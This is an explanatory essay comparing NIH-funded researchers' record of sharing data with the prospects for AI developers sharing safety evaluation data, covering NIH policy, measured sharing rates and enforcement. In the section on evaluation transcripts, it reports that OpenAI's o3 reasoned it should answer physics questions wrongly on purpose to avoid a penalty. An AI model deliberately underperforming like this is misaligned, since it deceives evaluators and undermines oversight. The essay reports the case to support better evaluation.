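# Does compliance with NIH data-sharing rules predict whether AI developers would share safety evaluation data?

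## What did the NIH ask researchers to share, and what is AI safety evaluation data?

Since 2003, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has asked the researchers it funds to share the data behind their findings, so that others can check the findings and put the data to new uses. Many researchers have not done so. Outsiders are now making a similar request of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They want enough detail about the companies' safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to do it, to check the results. Some laws already require part of that disclosure. It is unclear whether the companies will disclose the rest, but the NIH record contains two decades of evidence on whether people who agreed to share data did so.

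How useful that evidence is depends first on what NIH-funded researchers and AI developers are each required to do. The NIH has usually imposed a narrower obligation than a general duty to share data.

### NIH policy from 2003 to 2026

NIH (2003) issued its data-sharing policy in February, and it covered only large grants. Starting that October, NIH "expected" anyone requesting $500,000 or more in direct costs (the costs of the project itself, without the university's overheads) in any single year to include a plan for sharing data or state why sharing was not possible. Peer reviewers did not count the plan in the merit score. Program staff, the officials who manage grants, judged whether it was adequate.

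In its implementation guidance, NIH (2003) asked for a data-sharing plan of little more than a brief paragraph, placed after the research plan. A plan to share nothing could be fully acceptable under the 2003 policy. One of the guidance's sample plans was for a study of fewer than 20 people from the New York City area with Williams syndrome, a rare condition with distinctive facial features. The hypothetical applicant proposed to share no data because removing names would not hide such recognisable people.

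Where sharing was possible, NIH wanted researchers to share their final research data. This meant the dataset from which they had calculated their statistics, with enough documentation for an outsider to use it. The guidance said it "does not mean summary statistics or tables". The deadline was the day a journal accepted the main findings. NIH chose that date after commenters objected to sharing before publication, and it accepted that the people who collected the data could benefit from "first and continuing use but not from prolonged exclusive use". Small businesses on NIH's innovation grants could withhold data for four years after the award ended. NIH expected grant holders to carry out their sharing plans. If they did not, it could, for example, make sharing an explicit condition of a later award, which implies that sharing was often not an explicit condition of the current one.

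NIH asked for more in genetics. Its *Policy for Sharing of Data* (2007), in force from January 2008, applied to genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome for variants that go along with a trait or disease. NIH expected every investigator to send a description of the study (protocol, manuals, list of variables) to the public section of a central repository, an archive run by someone other than the researcher. The notice is inconsistent about participants' detailed genetic and health records. The main text "strongly encourages" investigators to submit them, while the summary at the end lists submission among the things NIH expects. Other scientists could apply to a committee of federal staff for access to these records. In return, contributors got an embargo of up to 12 months, during which others could analyse the data but not publish on them. NIH had first proposed nine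 months but extended the period after complaints.

The Genomic Data Sharing Policy of NIH (2014) took in all large-scale genomic data, human or not, for applications from January 2015 and whatever the size of the grant, although studies with fewer than 100 human participants generally fell outside it. An investigator working with human data had to do several things in sequence:

- submit a basic sharing plan with the application and a detailed one before the award;
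- register the study with NIH by the time data cleaning began;
- deposit the data in a repository that NIH had designated, with the protocols and survey instruments needed to interpret them.

NIH would then release the data to other scientists six months after submission began, or when a journal accepted the first paper if that came sooner. It dropped the embargo on publication, because users had found the various dates hard to track and risked breaking them by accident. Compliance became a special condition of the award, with loss of funding as a possible penalty. Institutions could still seek an exception, for instance where participants had not consented to sharing. Of all the NIH policies this one comes closest to a plain duty to hand over data by a date. (The duty to report the results of clinical trials is a separate matter with its own law.)

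NIH published its current general data-sharing policy in October 2020 (NIH, 2020), and it replaced the 2003 policy on 25 January 2023. It covers every NIH-funded project that generates scientific data, regardless of grant size. Researchers must submit a data management and sharing plan (DMS plan) and comply with the version that NIH approves. The plan sets out what data the project will share, where and when.

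Many commenters on the draft policy had asked NIH to make sharing the default, but NIH replied that the final policy "does not create a uniform requirement to share all scientific data". NIH instead added an expectation that researchers will "maximize the appropriate sharing" of data when they write their plans, and it accepts ethical, legal or technical reasons for limits if the plan describes them. Researchers can therefore comply fully while sharing little if their approved plan commits them to sharing little. They can also ask NIH to approve a revised plan during the project, with a later timeline or a different repository, so the final plan may differ from the original.

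In other respects the 2023 policy is stricter than its predecessor. It defines scientific data as recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate findings, whether or not a paper ever uses it, so it includes unpublished null results. It excludes laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens. Researchers must share the data by the time of the associated publication or the end of the award, whichever comes first. The approved plan becomes a term of the award, and NIH can respond to a breach by adding conditions, ending the award or weighing the breach in later funding decisions. However, data that no paper has used are not due until the award ends, when NIH can no longer terminate it. The only remaining sanction the policy names is the effect on the institution's future funding.

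Until 2026 NIH recommended that a DMS plan describe all this in two pages or less of prose. For applications due on or after 25 May 2026, NIH (2026) replaced the narrative with seven short elements. The first three are yes/no questions about whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing of scientific data", whether sharing will happen by publication or, for other findings, by the end of the award, and whether the data will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires. An applicant who answers no, or who foresees some other limit, has 300 words to give specific ethical, legal or technical reasons. The form also has one yes/no question on protecting participants, two on genomic data, and a table of at most 100 words that lists the expected types of data with a repository for each. Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan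 Format* (2026), a guide from Washington University in St. Louis, adds that the final form also allows "Not Applicable" and that the format is compulsory, although NIH calls it a pilot.

NIH had by then evaluated more than 1,100 plans. Most were acceptable as submitted or after minor revisions, but many were too long and included unnecessary details. NIH introduced the new form to reduce that burden and make compliance easier to monitor. In the announcement, *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026), NIH stressed that the 2023 policy itself "has not changed".

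That is formally right, but the promise is now easier to count and, because it is less specific, harder to break. A two-page plan could name a dataset, an archive and a date, which an outsider could later check. A "yes" to maximum appropriate sharing doesn't specify how much is appropriate. The table need not list every type of data, and the repository in it may be only an example. NIH recovers some of the lost detail through annual progress reports. Since October 2024, it has asked researchers to state in them whether the project has generated data, whether it has shared them, where, and under what permanent identifier.

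### A safety evaluation, layer by layer

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer commissions 200 questions about the practical problems someone would have to solve to make a toxic chemical weapon. Chemists write the answer key. The company tests a new model on the questions before releasing it, and the model gets 90 right. The company then publishes a system card, a report that describes the model's tests and their results. In it, the company reports a score of 45%, compares this with the 60% that trained chemists scored on the same questions, and concludes that the model is no substitute for an expert.

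The **summary score** is the layer that outsiders see most often, but they can do little with it alone. Its margin of error, for example, depends on the number of questions. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a larger pool, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 7 percentage points either way. With 20 questions, the margin would be about 22 points, and the gap between the model and the chemists could easily be due to chance.

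The score is calculated from the **result for each item**, which here means 200 rows, each marked right, wrong or refused. Suppose that 50 of the model's 110 failures were refusals. On the 150 questions it attempted, the model scored 60%, the same as the chemists. If a malicious user found a way around the refusals, the score on all 200 could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. The company's conclusion would then look much weaker, and nobody could have known this from the system card.

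Item results can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, analyzes many models' results on a well-known set of 1,000 puzzles meant to test simple deduction. (If wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of?) The analysis sorted the puzzles into three groups, and the puzzles in each group mainly had the answer's animal in common. Models' results seem to have differed partly because some models tended to name particular animals, which an average score would not show.

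**Full transcripts** record everything the model received, its reasoning and tool use, its final answer, and how the grader marked it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for them, with documented examples of scores that were too high or too low. Some models scored too high, for instance by finding the solutions to hacking puzzles on blogs. Others scored too low. A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of one Claude model, and OpenAI's o3 reasoned in one test that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because a good result would bring a penalty. Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs of an airline customer-service test and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered one measure of reliability by nearly half. Most of their examples involve agents, which are models that act through tools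 over many steps, and fewer things can go wrong with a plain list of chemistry questions. But a grader could still make the chemistry score wrong by rejecting a correct answer that uses different units, and only the transcripts would reveal the error.

The **test items**, meaning the questions and the answer key, let an outsider judge whether the test has much to do with weapons or mostly covers textbook chemistry. They are also the layer with the best reasons for secrecy. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers, and the answer key might help people who want to build weapons. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes held-back questions, access for verified users, or release after a fixed embargo to address the first problem. These remedies are sensible for ordinary benchmarks,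 but an embargo doesn't make a weapons recipe any less dangerous when it is eventually released.

The last part is the **methods** the company used to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. These include whether the company tested the final model or an earlier version, whether the safeguards were on, whether the model could search the web, and whether it got one attempt at each question or several. Such choices can change a score substantially. Kirgis and colleagues report that supplying a missing tool frequently improves performance by more than 10%. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the fullest list of what a reader needs in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of its 28 criteria concern methods, grading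 and comparison with humans. The standard covers only reporting, so a company can meet it with a bad test, but it is meant to let readers tell that the test is bad.

The company's 45% is a summary statistic, which the 2003 NIH guidance said did not count as data. The closest match to "final research data" is the item results, probably together with the transcripts, because nobody can re-mark an answer without reading it. A developer could therefore publish a long system card full of scores without sharing any data by NIH's 2003 standard.

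Developers choose separately who receives each layer. They can publish it, send it to a regulator, or show it to a vetted assessor, an outside evaluator to whom the company grants confidential access. Such restricted access is already common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their tests with particular outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers redact sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent body, and include that body's statement about them in the report.

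How much an assessor sees varies widely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of disclosure about a company's internal tests. At the lowest level, the company only asserts something about its results, perhaps as a yes or no. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A bare attestation carries about as much information as a ticked box on the 2026 NIH form. The middle level adds methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. The assessor gets full reports and transcripts only at the highest level. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts may contain hazardous material or expose weak points in a model's safeguards, and they suggest redaction and non-disclosure agreements.

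All of this would be familiar to a biomedical researcher. NIH's 2003 guidance described data enclaves, secure settings where approved researchers analyse records too sensitive to distribute. It suggested releasing a redacted version to the public and keeping a fuller one in the enclave. NIH treats controlled access as a form of sharing. Controlled access to evaluation data can count as sharing too, as long as giving data to a regulator is not counted as releasing it to the public.

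### Five tests of an honoured promise

Studies of data sharing often report a single rate, but some count declared sharing, a promise that data are or will be available, while others count actual sharing, which means that an outsider can obtain the data. Dividing "honoured" into five tests helps show which of them each figure covers. For AI developers, the promise may come from a law or from a safety framework, the document in which a developer says how it will test for and handle severe risks.

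| Test | A dataset from an NIH grant | The 200-question chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | The approved plan commits the researcher to sharing these data | A law, safety framework or public pledge commits the developer to giving this layer to this recipient |
| Delivered | An outsider who qualifies for access can obtain the data | The recipient actually has what the developer promised |
| On time | The data arrive by publication or the end of the award, whichever is earlier | The data arrive by the agreed date, such as the day of the model's release |
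| Complete | Nothing the plan covered is missing, apart from limits it stated | All 200 questions and every run are there, apart from redactions the developer declared |
| Usable | The documentation allows a competent stranger to repeat the analysis | The recipient can recompute the 45% and see what lies behind it |

The first test matters because a researcher can share nothing without breaking a promise, as the applicant with the Williams syndrome study did. A survey that counts every grant without public data as a failure will therefore overstate how often researchers broke their promises. Vague promises cause the opposite error, because it is hard to fail the test of completeness after promising only "appropriate" sharing. The same is true for a developer that promises to publish "key results". If AI companies turn out to keep nearly all their promises, the next step is to check how much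 they promised.

One compliance record predicts another if knowing the first makes forecasts of the second more accurate. NIH grant holders' compliance would predict AI developers' compliance only if the conditions that raised or lowered sharing among grant holders are also present among developers and affect sharing in the same way. Similar percentages in the two groups would not be enough.

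## How much data did NIH-funded researchers share, and what changed the rate?

The best figure for making predictions from the NIH record would be the share of promised datasets that outsiders can obtain, but no such figure seems to exist for NIH as a whole. Researchers have mostly counted papers that mention open data, which is easier, and only a few have then looked for the data.

### Open data in NIH-funded papers

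In the largest recent count, *Who Funds Open Data Sharing*, Lawrimore, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a program that detects open data on 951,949 open-access biomedical research papers published between January 2024 and June 2025. A bibliographic database linked 85,144 of these to NIH, by far the largest funder in the set. The program detected open data in 16.4% of the NIH-linked papers, or about 14,000. That rate is higher than the average for papers with any identified funder, but well below the highest rates among large funders.

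| Funder | Papers with detected open data |
|---|---|
| Agence Nationale de la Recherche (France) | 24.4% |
| Wellcome Trust (UK) | 22.1% |
| US National Science Foundation | 20.3% |
| UK Research and Innovation | 17.6% |
| NIH | 16.4% |
| *All papers with an identified funder* | 11.7% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 11.4% |
| *All papers* | 8.7% |

The ranking is weak evidence about whose policy works best, because funders pay for different kinds of research. Researchers in genetics and structural biology routinely deposit their data, and some journals in those fields require it for publication. In *Nature Structural & Molecular Biology*, the sharing rate was 86.1% (130 of 151 papers). Patients' records are much harder to release, and NIH pays for many studies of patients. Lawrimore and colleagues did not adjust for field, and they say they cannot attribute the differences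 between funders to policy.

The program they used, oddpub, searches a paper's text for stock phrases about sharing, repository names, and accession numbers (the catalogue numbers archives give datasets). It counts a paper only if the researchers put new data in a recognised repository, with an accession number or a lasting link. It does not count spreadsheets attached to the article, offers to send data on request, or statements that the researchers reused someone else's data.

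The program also misses many papers with open data. In a check at the University of Edinburgh, it detected only 52% of them, and 61.8% of those that also had a data-sharing statement, a note on whether and how readers can get the paper's data. It found open data in 65.6% of papers in *Scientific Data*, but the true rate should be close to 100% because the journal exists to publish descriptions of deposited datasets. Part of the problem is that 69% of the papers in the whole set were available only in a web format that can lack statements added late in publication. Where Lawrimore and colleagues had both that format and the finished PDF, they found about 52% more statements by working from the PDF.

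If the program caught 52% of the NIH-funded papers with open data, as it did with the Edinburgh papers, the true rate would be about 32%. This correction is rough because the Edinburgh papers may have been easier or harder for the program to read. The program also errs in the other direction, because it detects statements that data are available, and no one opened the 14,000 links to check that the data were there.

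The measured rate of data sharing can depend more on how strictly a program defines open data than on anything researchers do. An earlier team used an older version of oddpub and estimated that 17% of research papers from 2020 shared data, about twice the 8.7% in the new count. Sharing almost certainly did not halve in the meantime. The newer version no longer counts files attached to articles, many of which the older version counted. Lawrimore and colleagues point out that this change outweighed five more years of policy and a much better method of reading the papers, both of which should have raised the measured rate.

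### Why 16.4% is not a compliance rate

Even with perfect detection of shared data, this figure would not measure how many researchers kept their promises, because most of them had probably not made one. The 2023 policy applies only to applications submitted on or after 25 January 2023, as University at Albany's *How is the 2023 NIH Data Management and Sharing Policy different* explains. An application must pass two levels of review before NIH pays anything, and the researchers then have to do the work and publish it. Most of the papers from 2024, and probably many from 2025, must therefore have come from grants under the old rules, which did not require a data-sharing plan from smaller projects.

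NIH is only now bringing those older grants into the new system. Its *Implementation Update* (2026) requires recipients to file a plan with their fiscal year 2027 progress report for every active award expected to generate scientific data, including awards made under the 2003 policy.

Some researchers in the remaining 84% may also have shared everything they were required to share. Depositing patients' records in an archive that vets its users meets NIH's definition of sharing, but the deposit may not count as open data. Other papers credit an NIH grant but contain no new data to share. So the 16.4% is best read as the percentage of NIH-funded papers in which the program finds a pointer to open data. It will be a useful baseline once most NIH-funded papers come from grants covered by the 2023 policy.

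In *An assessment of data and code sharing in research*, Vorland, Chung and colleagues (2026) read 400 papers and also looked for their data. The papers were published between April 2017 and April 2022 and credited the Nathan Shock Centers, a group of NIH-funded centres that study the biology of ageing. About half (199) had no data-sharing statement. Another 195 stated that their data were publicly available, and Vorland and colleagues found at least some of the individual measurements for 63% of these, or roughly 31% of all 400 papers.

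Whether the data could be found depended heavily on where the paper said they were. When a paper named a repository, which in this study could be any public website, the data were there 90% of the time, compared with 40% for supplementary files. When a paper said the data were in the paper itself, Vorland and colleagues found only summaries, never individual measurements. They suggest that some authors may not know the difference between data and summary statistics, or may have picked whichever stock sentence would get them through review. One paper directed readers to a website for its analysis code, but the site's domain had expired and now led to lewd advertising.

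The 31% is close to the corrected estimate of 32% from the larger count, but the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

The larger count covers declared repository deposits across all of biomedicine, while Vorland and colleagues counted data they found, in repositories or elsewhere, in one field and in earlier years. They did not check whether the data were complete.

### Two institutes, two ways of sharing trial data

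Clinical trials offer a better test of what changes the rate, because two NIH institutes ran different systems at the same time. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) has had a data-sharing policy since 1989 and a central repository since 2000. Researchers whose studies had at least 500 participants, or direct costs of at least $500,000 in any year, had to deposit each patient's data there. NHLBI staff decided whether to grant outsiders' requests for the data.

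Until 2017, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) left data from its trials with the research groups that ran them. Outsiders could apply to a group for its data only after it had published its main analysis, and the group decided whether to share the data based on the proposal's merits and feasibility.

*Clinical trial data sharing* (Rowhani-Farid, Grewal and colleagues, 2023) compared data sharing in studies funded by the heart institute and the cancer institute. The studies finished between 2010 and 2013 and either enrolled at least 500 people or had total costs of at least $1 million in some year. The heart institute had 77 such studies. The cancer institute had 134, and the researchers picked 77 that were similar to the heart studies in completion date, size and cost. They searched the heart institute's repository in 2021 and 2022, by which time every team had had at least seven years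 to share its data.

Twenty of the 77 heart trials had shared data (26%), compared with four of the 77 cancer trials (5%). The odds of sharing were 20 to 57 for heart trials and 4 to 73 for cancer trials, an odds ratio of 6.4. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.1 to 19.8) because there were so few trials, but it excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also counted what people did with the data. Under both systems the original teams wrote most of the follow-up papers:

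| | Heart institute | Cancer institute |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that shared data | 20 of 77 | 4 of 77 |
| Follow-up papers with an original team member | 188 | 65 |
| Follow-up papers by outsiders only | 53 | 2 |
| Trials that led to an outsiders' paper | 6 | 2 |

One trial, TOPCAT, accounts for 23 of the 53 papers by outsiders. It tested the drug spironolactone in a type of heart failure and found no benefit on its main outcome. The team deposited the data two years after publishing, and 15 of the 23 outside papers re-examined that main outcome. TOPCAT is a good example of why data from a disappointing trial are worth having. It is much weaker evidence for repositories in general, since 14 of the 20 heart trials that shared data led to no outside paper. The heart institute's advantage in outside use is 6 to 2 when measured by trials instead of papers, and that difference could easily be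 due to chance.

The gap in sharing is harder to dismiss, but the repository may not explain all of it. Only 11 of the 20 heart trials counted as sharing had data in the repository. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also counted a trial if its registry entry or main paper indicated shared data or an intention to share, and they did not request data or test links. Some of the other nine trials may therefore have only declared that they shared or would share. If only the 11 repository trials count for the heart institute, its rate drops to 14% and the odds ratio to about 3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.9 to 10. This test is harsh because it still counts all four cancer trials, however they shared, but under it the gap between the institutes is no longer clearly different from chance.

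The count may also have missed sharing at the cancer institute. Anyone can look up a dataset in a central repository, but only the people involved know when a research group emails a file to a colleague. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues wrote to researchers from 14 of the cancer trials. Two of these trials had shared data privately for other people's meta-analyses, and researchers from seven never answered. If the remaining 63 cancer trials had shared privately at the same rate, nine more would have shared, bringing the cancer institute's total to 13 of 77, or 17%. Two trials are a poor basis for such a calculation, and some heart trials probably shared privately too. Still, part of the measured gap may be due to private sharing that the count missed.

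The two groups of studies also differed in design. Of the studies, 36 of the 77 on heart disease and 24 of those on cancer were observational, meaning that researchers followed people without assigning a treatment. The matching did not adjust for this, and it would explain some of the difference in sharing if teams share observational data more readily.

The heart institute had a repository, a specific duty to deposit data, and staff who decided on access instead of the original team. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these three, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the institute. I think together they raised sharing, though perhaps by less than the headline ratio.

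The heart institute still failed to get data from about three quarters of its trials. Its officials told Rowhani-Farid and colleagues that they had struggled at first to track which trials were eligible for sharing.

### Monitoring and penalties

NIH had a similar problem on a larger scale when the 2023 policy began. It funds almost 50,000 new and continuing grants a year, led by more than 43,000 researchers at about 2,500 institutions, according to *Data Science* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined whether NIH staff had the guidance they needed to judge DMS plans and to tell whether researchers were following them.

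NIH had planned to decide by July 2021 how staff would assess researchers' data-sharing plans, but it missed that deadline and then moved it several times. Officials said they had put informing the public first. In late February 2023, a month after the data-sharing policy took effect, NIH issued guidance and told auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it considered the matter closed. GAO disagreed. NIH was still rewriting the checklist for judging plans, and the annual progress report form that staff were supposed to use to check compliance had no questions about it.

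In July 2026 GAO still listed both recommendations as only partially addressed. In its note on the second, GAO repeats its complaint about the form, but that complaint seems out of date. Since October 2024, according to Boston University's *NIH RPPR Changes*, researchers who have not shared data as planned have had to report what they are doing to correct this. GAO's other complaint, that NIH has not shown it has put the compliance guidance into practice, may well still be valid.

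Other agencies have had the same difficulty. In GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), 11 of 19 federal agencies reported that they had not fully set up ways to ensure researchers followed public-access rules. Officials blamed a lack of resources and the difficulty of tracking compliance.

NIH had evaluated about 1,100 data-sharing plans by February 2026, but it gave no figure in its notice for how many of the planned datasets had appeared. That is a small number of plans compared with the number of grants, and finding a plan acceptable does not show that the researchers shared the data. The end of a grant, when unpublished data are due, is a particularly weak point. In the fall of 2024, 959 NIH awards had overdue final progress reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *GAO urges NIH to up oversight on ‘delinquent’ reports, unused funds*.

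NIH publishes one set of compliance figures, but they mostly concern people who receive data. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests for genomic data up to July 2018, or about 0.1%. The violations include improper use, security failures, publication before an embargo ended, and researchers' errors in preparing data for submission. The figures would not include a researcher who never submitted data.

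The 2023 policy's penalties for withholding data are serious on paper, but there is no publicly documented case of NIH cutting or delaying a grant for that reason. There may have been some, since a warning or an extra condition can stay between the agency and a university, but penalties that other researchers don't hear about are unlikely to worry them much.

NIH has also made it easier for researchers to change their data-sharing plans. They used to need NIH's approval, but since 1 October 2026 they have only had to report a change in their next progress report, even if it concerns the repository or the sharing date. NIH presents this as a reduction in paperwork, and research plans do change for good reasons. But a researcher about to miss a deadline can now move it, so future compliance rates may rise without any more data being available. Anyone who wants to measure whether researchers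 kept their promises will need the original plans as well as the latest ones.

### What happened when NIH held back money over papers

NIH has enforced its public access policy much more firmly than its data-sharing rules. The policy requires researchers to put the accepted manuscripts of their NIH-funded papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. It does not cover the data behind those papers, but it is a useful comparison because NIH first asked researchers to deposit their manuscripts, then required it, and then added an automatic penalty for not doing so.

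Albanese's *Is the NIH Mandate Working* reports that compliance was 4% while the policy was voluntary and approached 60% after Congress made deposit mandatory in late 2007. By March 2012, a White House science council put the figure at 75%, according to *NIH to Enforce OA Policy* in The Scientist, which described enforcement up to then as loose, if there was any.

NIH had the power to enforce the rule in those years. Poynder (2012), in *Open Access Mandates*, asked the agency whether it was true that it had no way to do so. NIH answered that the policy was a term of every award and that it could take enforcement action over breaches, though it would generally give researchers a chance to correct them first. Its position on data sharing today is similar.

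A grant usually runs for several years, but NIH releases the money a year at a time. In November 2012 NIH announced in *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* that staff would hold the next year's award if any paper from the grant was missing from the archive, and would release it once the researchers had shown that they complied. NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes, told its grant holders in *Progress Reports and the Public Access Policy* (2013) that the delays applied to budget years starting on or after 1 July 2013.

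Deposits had already surged by the first days of that July, as Price reported in *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (2013). Few researchers can have lost money by then, so the announcement itself probably caused much of the increase. By April 2014 compliance had risen from 75% to 82%, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014), which summarizes a report in *Nature*. NIH did not track how many grants it had delayed. University of Maryland's *NIH Public Access Compliance* cites an NIH statement that the rule had delayed about 20% of continuation awards. It is unclear whether that applied to all of NIH, but if it did, researchers had good reason to take the threat seriously.

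The rise of seven percentage points means that more than a quarter of the missing papers had been made available. Compliance also rose at the Wellcome Trust, which withheld 63 grant payments in a year over papers that were not freely available. Its rate went from 55% in March 2012 to 69% two years later.

Without an experiment, the penalty's effect is hard to separate from other changes. Compliance had been rising before the penalty, and NIH improved its reporting software at about the same time. Better information may also have helped. Levett's *Helping Principal Investigators Comply with the NIH Public Access Policy* reports that compliance at George Washington University rose from 73% to 92% in the four months after a database of compliance for individual papers became available. Librarians there used it to find the missing papers and help researchers deposit them. This evidence comes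 from one university. Its researchers also knew they could be penalized for noncompliance, so the database and the penalty probably worked together.

The rate rose by more than 50 points after the request became a requirement, and by seven points after the funding penalty. The later papers may have been the hardest to get, since the willing researchers had already complied, but the figures don't support the idea that only financial penalties matter.

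infoDOCKET's *Do Authors Comply When Funders Enforce Open Access to Research* (2018) reproduces part of an analysis that found around 90% of NIH-funded papers free to read, compared with 23% for a Canadian funder of social science. The analysis counted any paper that was free to read, including on a journal's own website, so the 90% figure does not show a rise from 82%.

### Why a paper is easier to hand over than a dataset

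The paper is already finished when the deposit rule applies, so the researcher only has to upload a file, and some journals upload it for the author (Penn State Open Science, *New NIH Open Access Policy goes into effect July 1, 2025*, 2025). Depositing the manuscript also gives rivals little that they could not get from the journal, because the findings are about to become public.

Sharing a dataset takes much more work, because someone has to clean it, explain what each variable means, remove or protect personal details, and find a suitable archive. In *Supporting researcher compliance*, Corrales-Guerrero, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research leaders at a children's hospital in Ohio in 2024. Only 39% thought their team could meet NIH's timeline for sharing, and 40% thought they had the expertise to identify the right repository, while 68% considered carrying out a DMS plan a significant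 burden. One respondent complained that preparing data was expensive and that NIH expected researchers to pay for it from grants whose budget limits had not risen in decades.

The survey covers a single hospital, and 55 of the 155 people contacted replied, perhaps those with the most complaints. Some respondents said that colleagues in the hospital's genomics centre had an established routine for depositing data, while researchers elsewhere in the hospital found it very difficult. Both groups faced the same rules and penalties but had different levels of support. This suggests that some of the missing data reflect a lack of help more than a wish to keep data private, although researchers also have motives for withholding.

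Compliance is also easier to check for papers than for data. Florida State University's *NIH Public Access* explains that each deposited paper gets a PubMed Central reference number, which researchers must include when they cite their NIH-funded papers in applications and reports. A paper without a number can count as provisionally compliant for up to three months after publication. An administrator can therefore see that a number is missing, without knowing the science, and hold the money until the researcher provides it.

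NIH has no equally simple way to check data sharing. It would first need to know which datasets a project had produced, including those from experiments that never led to a paper. It would then need to open the files and decide whether they were complete and usable, and whether any limits on access were justified. Asking for dataset identifiers in progress reports is an improvement because it lets NIH check that something is in an archive, though not that everything the researcher promised is there.

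The same difference exists in AI. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a system card by the day it releases a model, so a rule requiring one would be about as easy to enforce as the rule on papers. Item results and transcripts are harder to check, as the researchers' data is, because an outsider who receives 150 of 200 transcripts may be unable to tell that 50 are missing. The rise to 82% is therefore encouraging evidence that rules can work for required documents with a clear deadline and an automatic penalty, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether developers would share the evaluation data behind those documents.

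## What is a data-sharing statement worth?

A data-sharing statement is as easy to check for as a deposited manuscript, and journals that require statements mostly get them. It is harder to know whether a reader who follows the statement will get the data. Several teams have tested this by searching the places that authors named or by emailing the authors. Success rates ranged from about 7% to 90%, and much of the difference came from what the authors had promised.

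### What authors commit themselves to

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the leading general medical journals, originally proposed in 2016 that anyone publishing a clinical trial should have to share each patient's data, with identifying details removed. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2016) argues that researchers have an ethical obligation to let others use the results responsibly, because patients in trials have put themselves at risk.

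A year of comments persuaded the committee that journals could not yet require everyone to share data. *Data Sharing Statements for Clinical Trials* (Taichman, Sahni and colleagues, 2017) announced the committee's weaker rule. Since July 2018, anyone who submits a trial report to a member journal has had to include a data-sharing statement. They must state whether they will share individual patients' data, which data and other documents (such as the analysis plan) they will share, when and for how long, and who can get access and how.

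Authors can answer no when asked whether they will share their data. *Ten (not so) simple rules for clinical trial data-sharing* (2023) notes that only the statement is compulsory. According to *Data Sharing and Reproducibility*, the author instructions of the Canadian medical journal BCMJ, "undecided" is the only answer that journals refuse. An author who answers yes can still attach an embargo or other conditions.

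PLOS, a non-profit publisher, requires authors to make the data behind their findings available, with rare exceptions, and to say in a data-sharing statement where the data are. BioMed Central, a commercial publisher, also requires a statement but accepts an offer to supply data on "reasonable request".

In principle, readers can learn from a statement how to get the data, or at least that the authors won't share it. But authors write the statement while an editor is deciding whether to publish their paper. Agreeing to share has no immediate downside at that point, and some authors feel that an open refusal would count against them.

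### From 487 trials to 17 datasets

In *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021) examined 487 trial reports from the first 21 months of the ICMJE rule, drawn from *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 334 of the reports the authors declared that they would share data, and in 89 of those they named a repository. When Danchev and colleagues checked on 10 April 2020, the repositories listed data from 17 of the 89 trials as open to applications, but nobody applied for the data.

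| | NIH-funded trials | Industry-funded trials | All trials, including other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors declared sharing | 40 of 45 (89%) | 114 of 186 (61%) | 334 of 487 (69%) |
| Declared sharing through a repository | 22 of 40 (55%) | 46 of 114 (40%) | 89 of 334 (27%) |
| Data found in the repository | 7 of 22 (32%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 17 of 89 (19%) |

NIH-funded researchers were the most likely to declare that they would share data and companies the least likely, and differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant (P = 0.32 across the four types of funding), because it depends on only seven datasets in each group. So the study gives good evidence that NIH-funded researchers promised to share more often than companies did, but only weak evidence that they were better at keeping the promise.

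Drug companies that had joined a shared platform for handling data requests declared data sharing for 57% of their trials, about the same as industry as a whole.

Of the 72 missing datasets, 37 had been promised only after an embargo or regulators' approval of the product, so some may not have been due yet. For example, data from a paper published in January 2020 with a one-year embargo would not have been due by April. If all 37 are left out, 17 of the remaining 52 datasets had been deposited, or about a third. That figure is rough because some of the embargoes may already have run out, and some of the other 35 teams may have been planning to deposit later without having named a date. Nobody could tell which, because only 20 of the 89 papers had even basic information about their dataset logged in the repository. Danchev and colleagues recommend creating that entry by the time of publication,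 with a time stamp and a planned release date, so that readers can distinguish a late dataset from one that isn't due.

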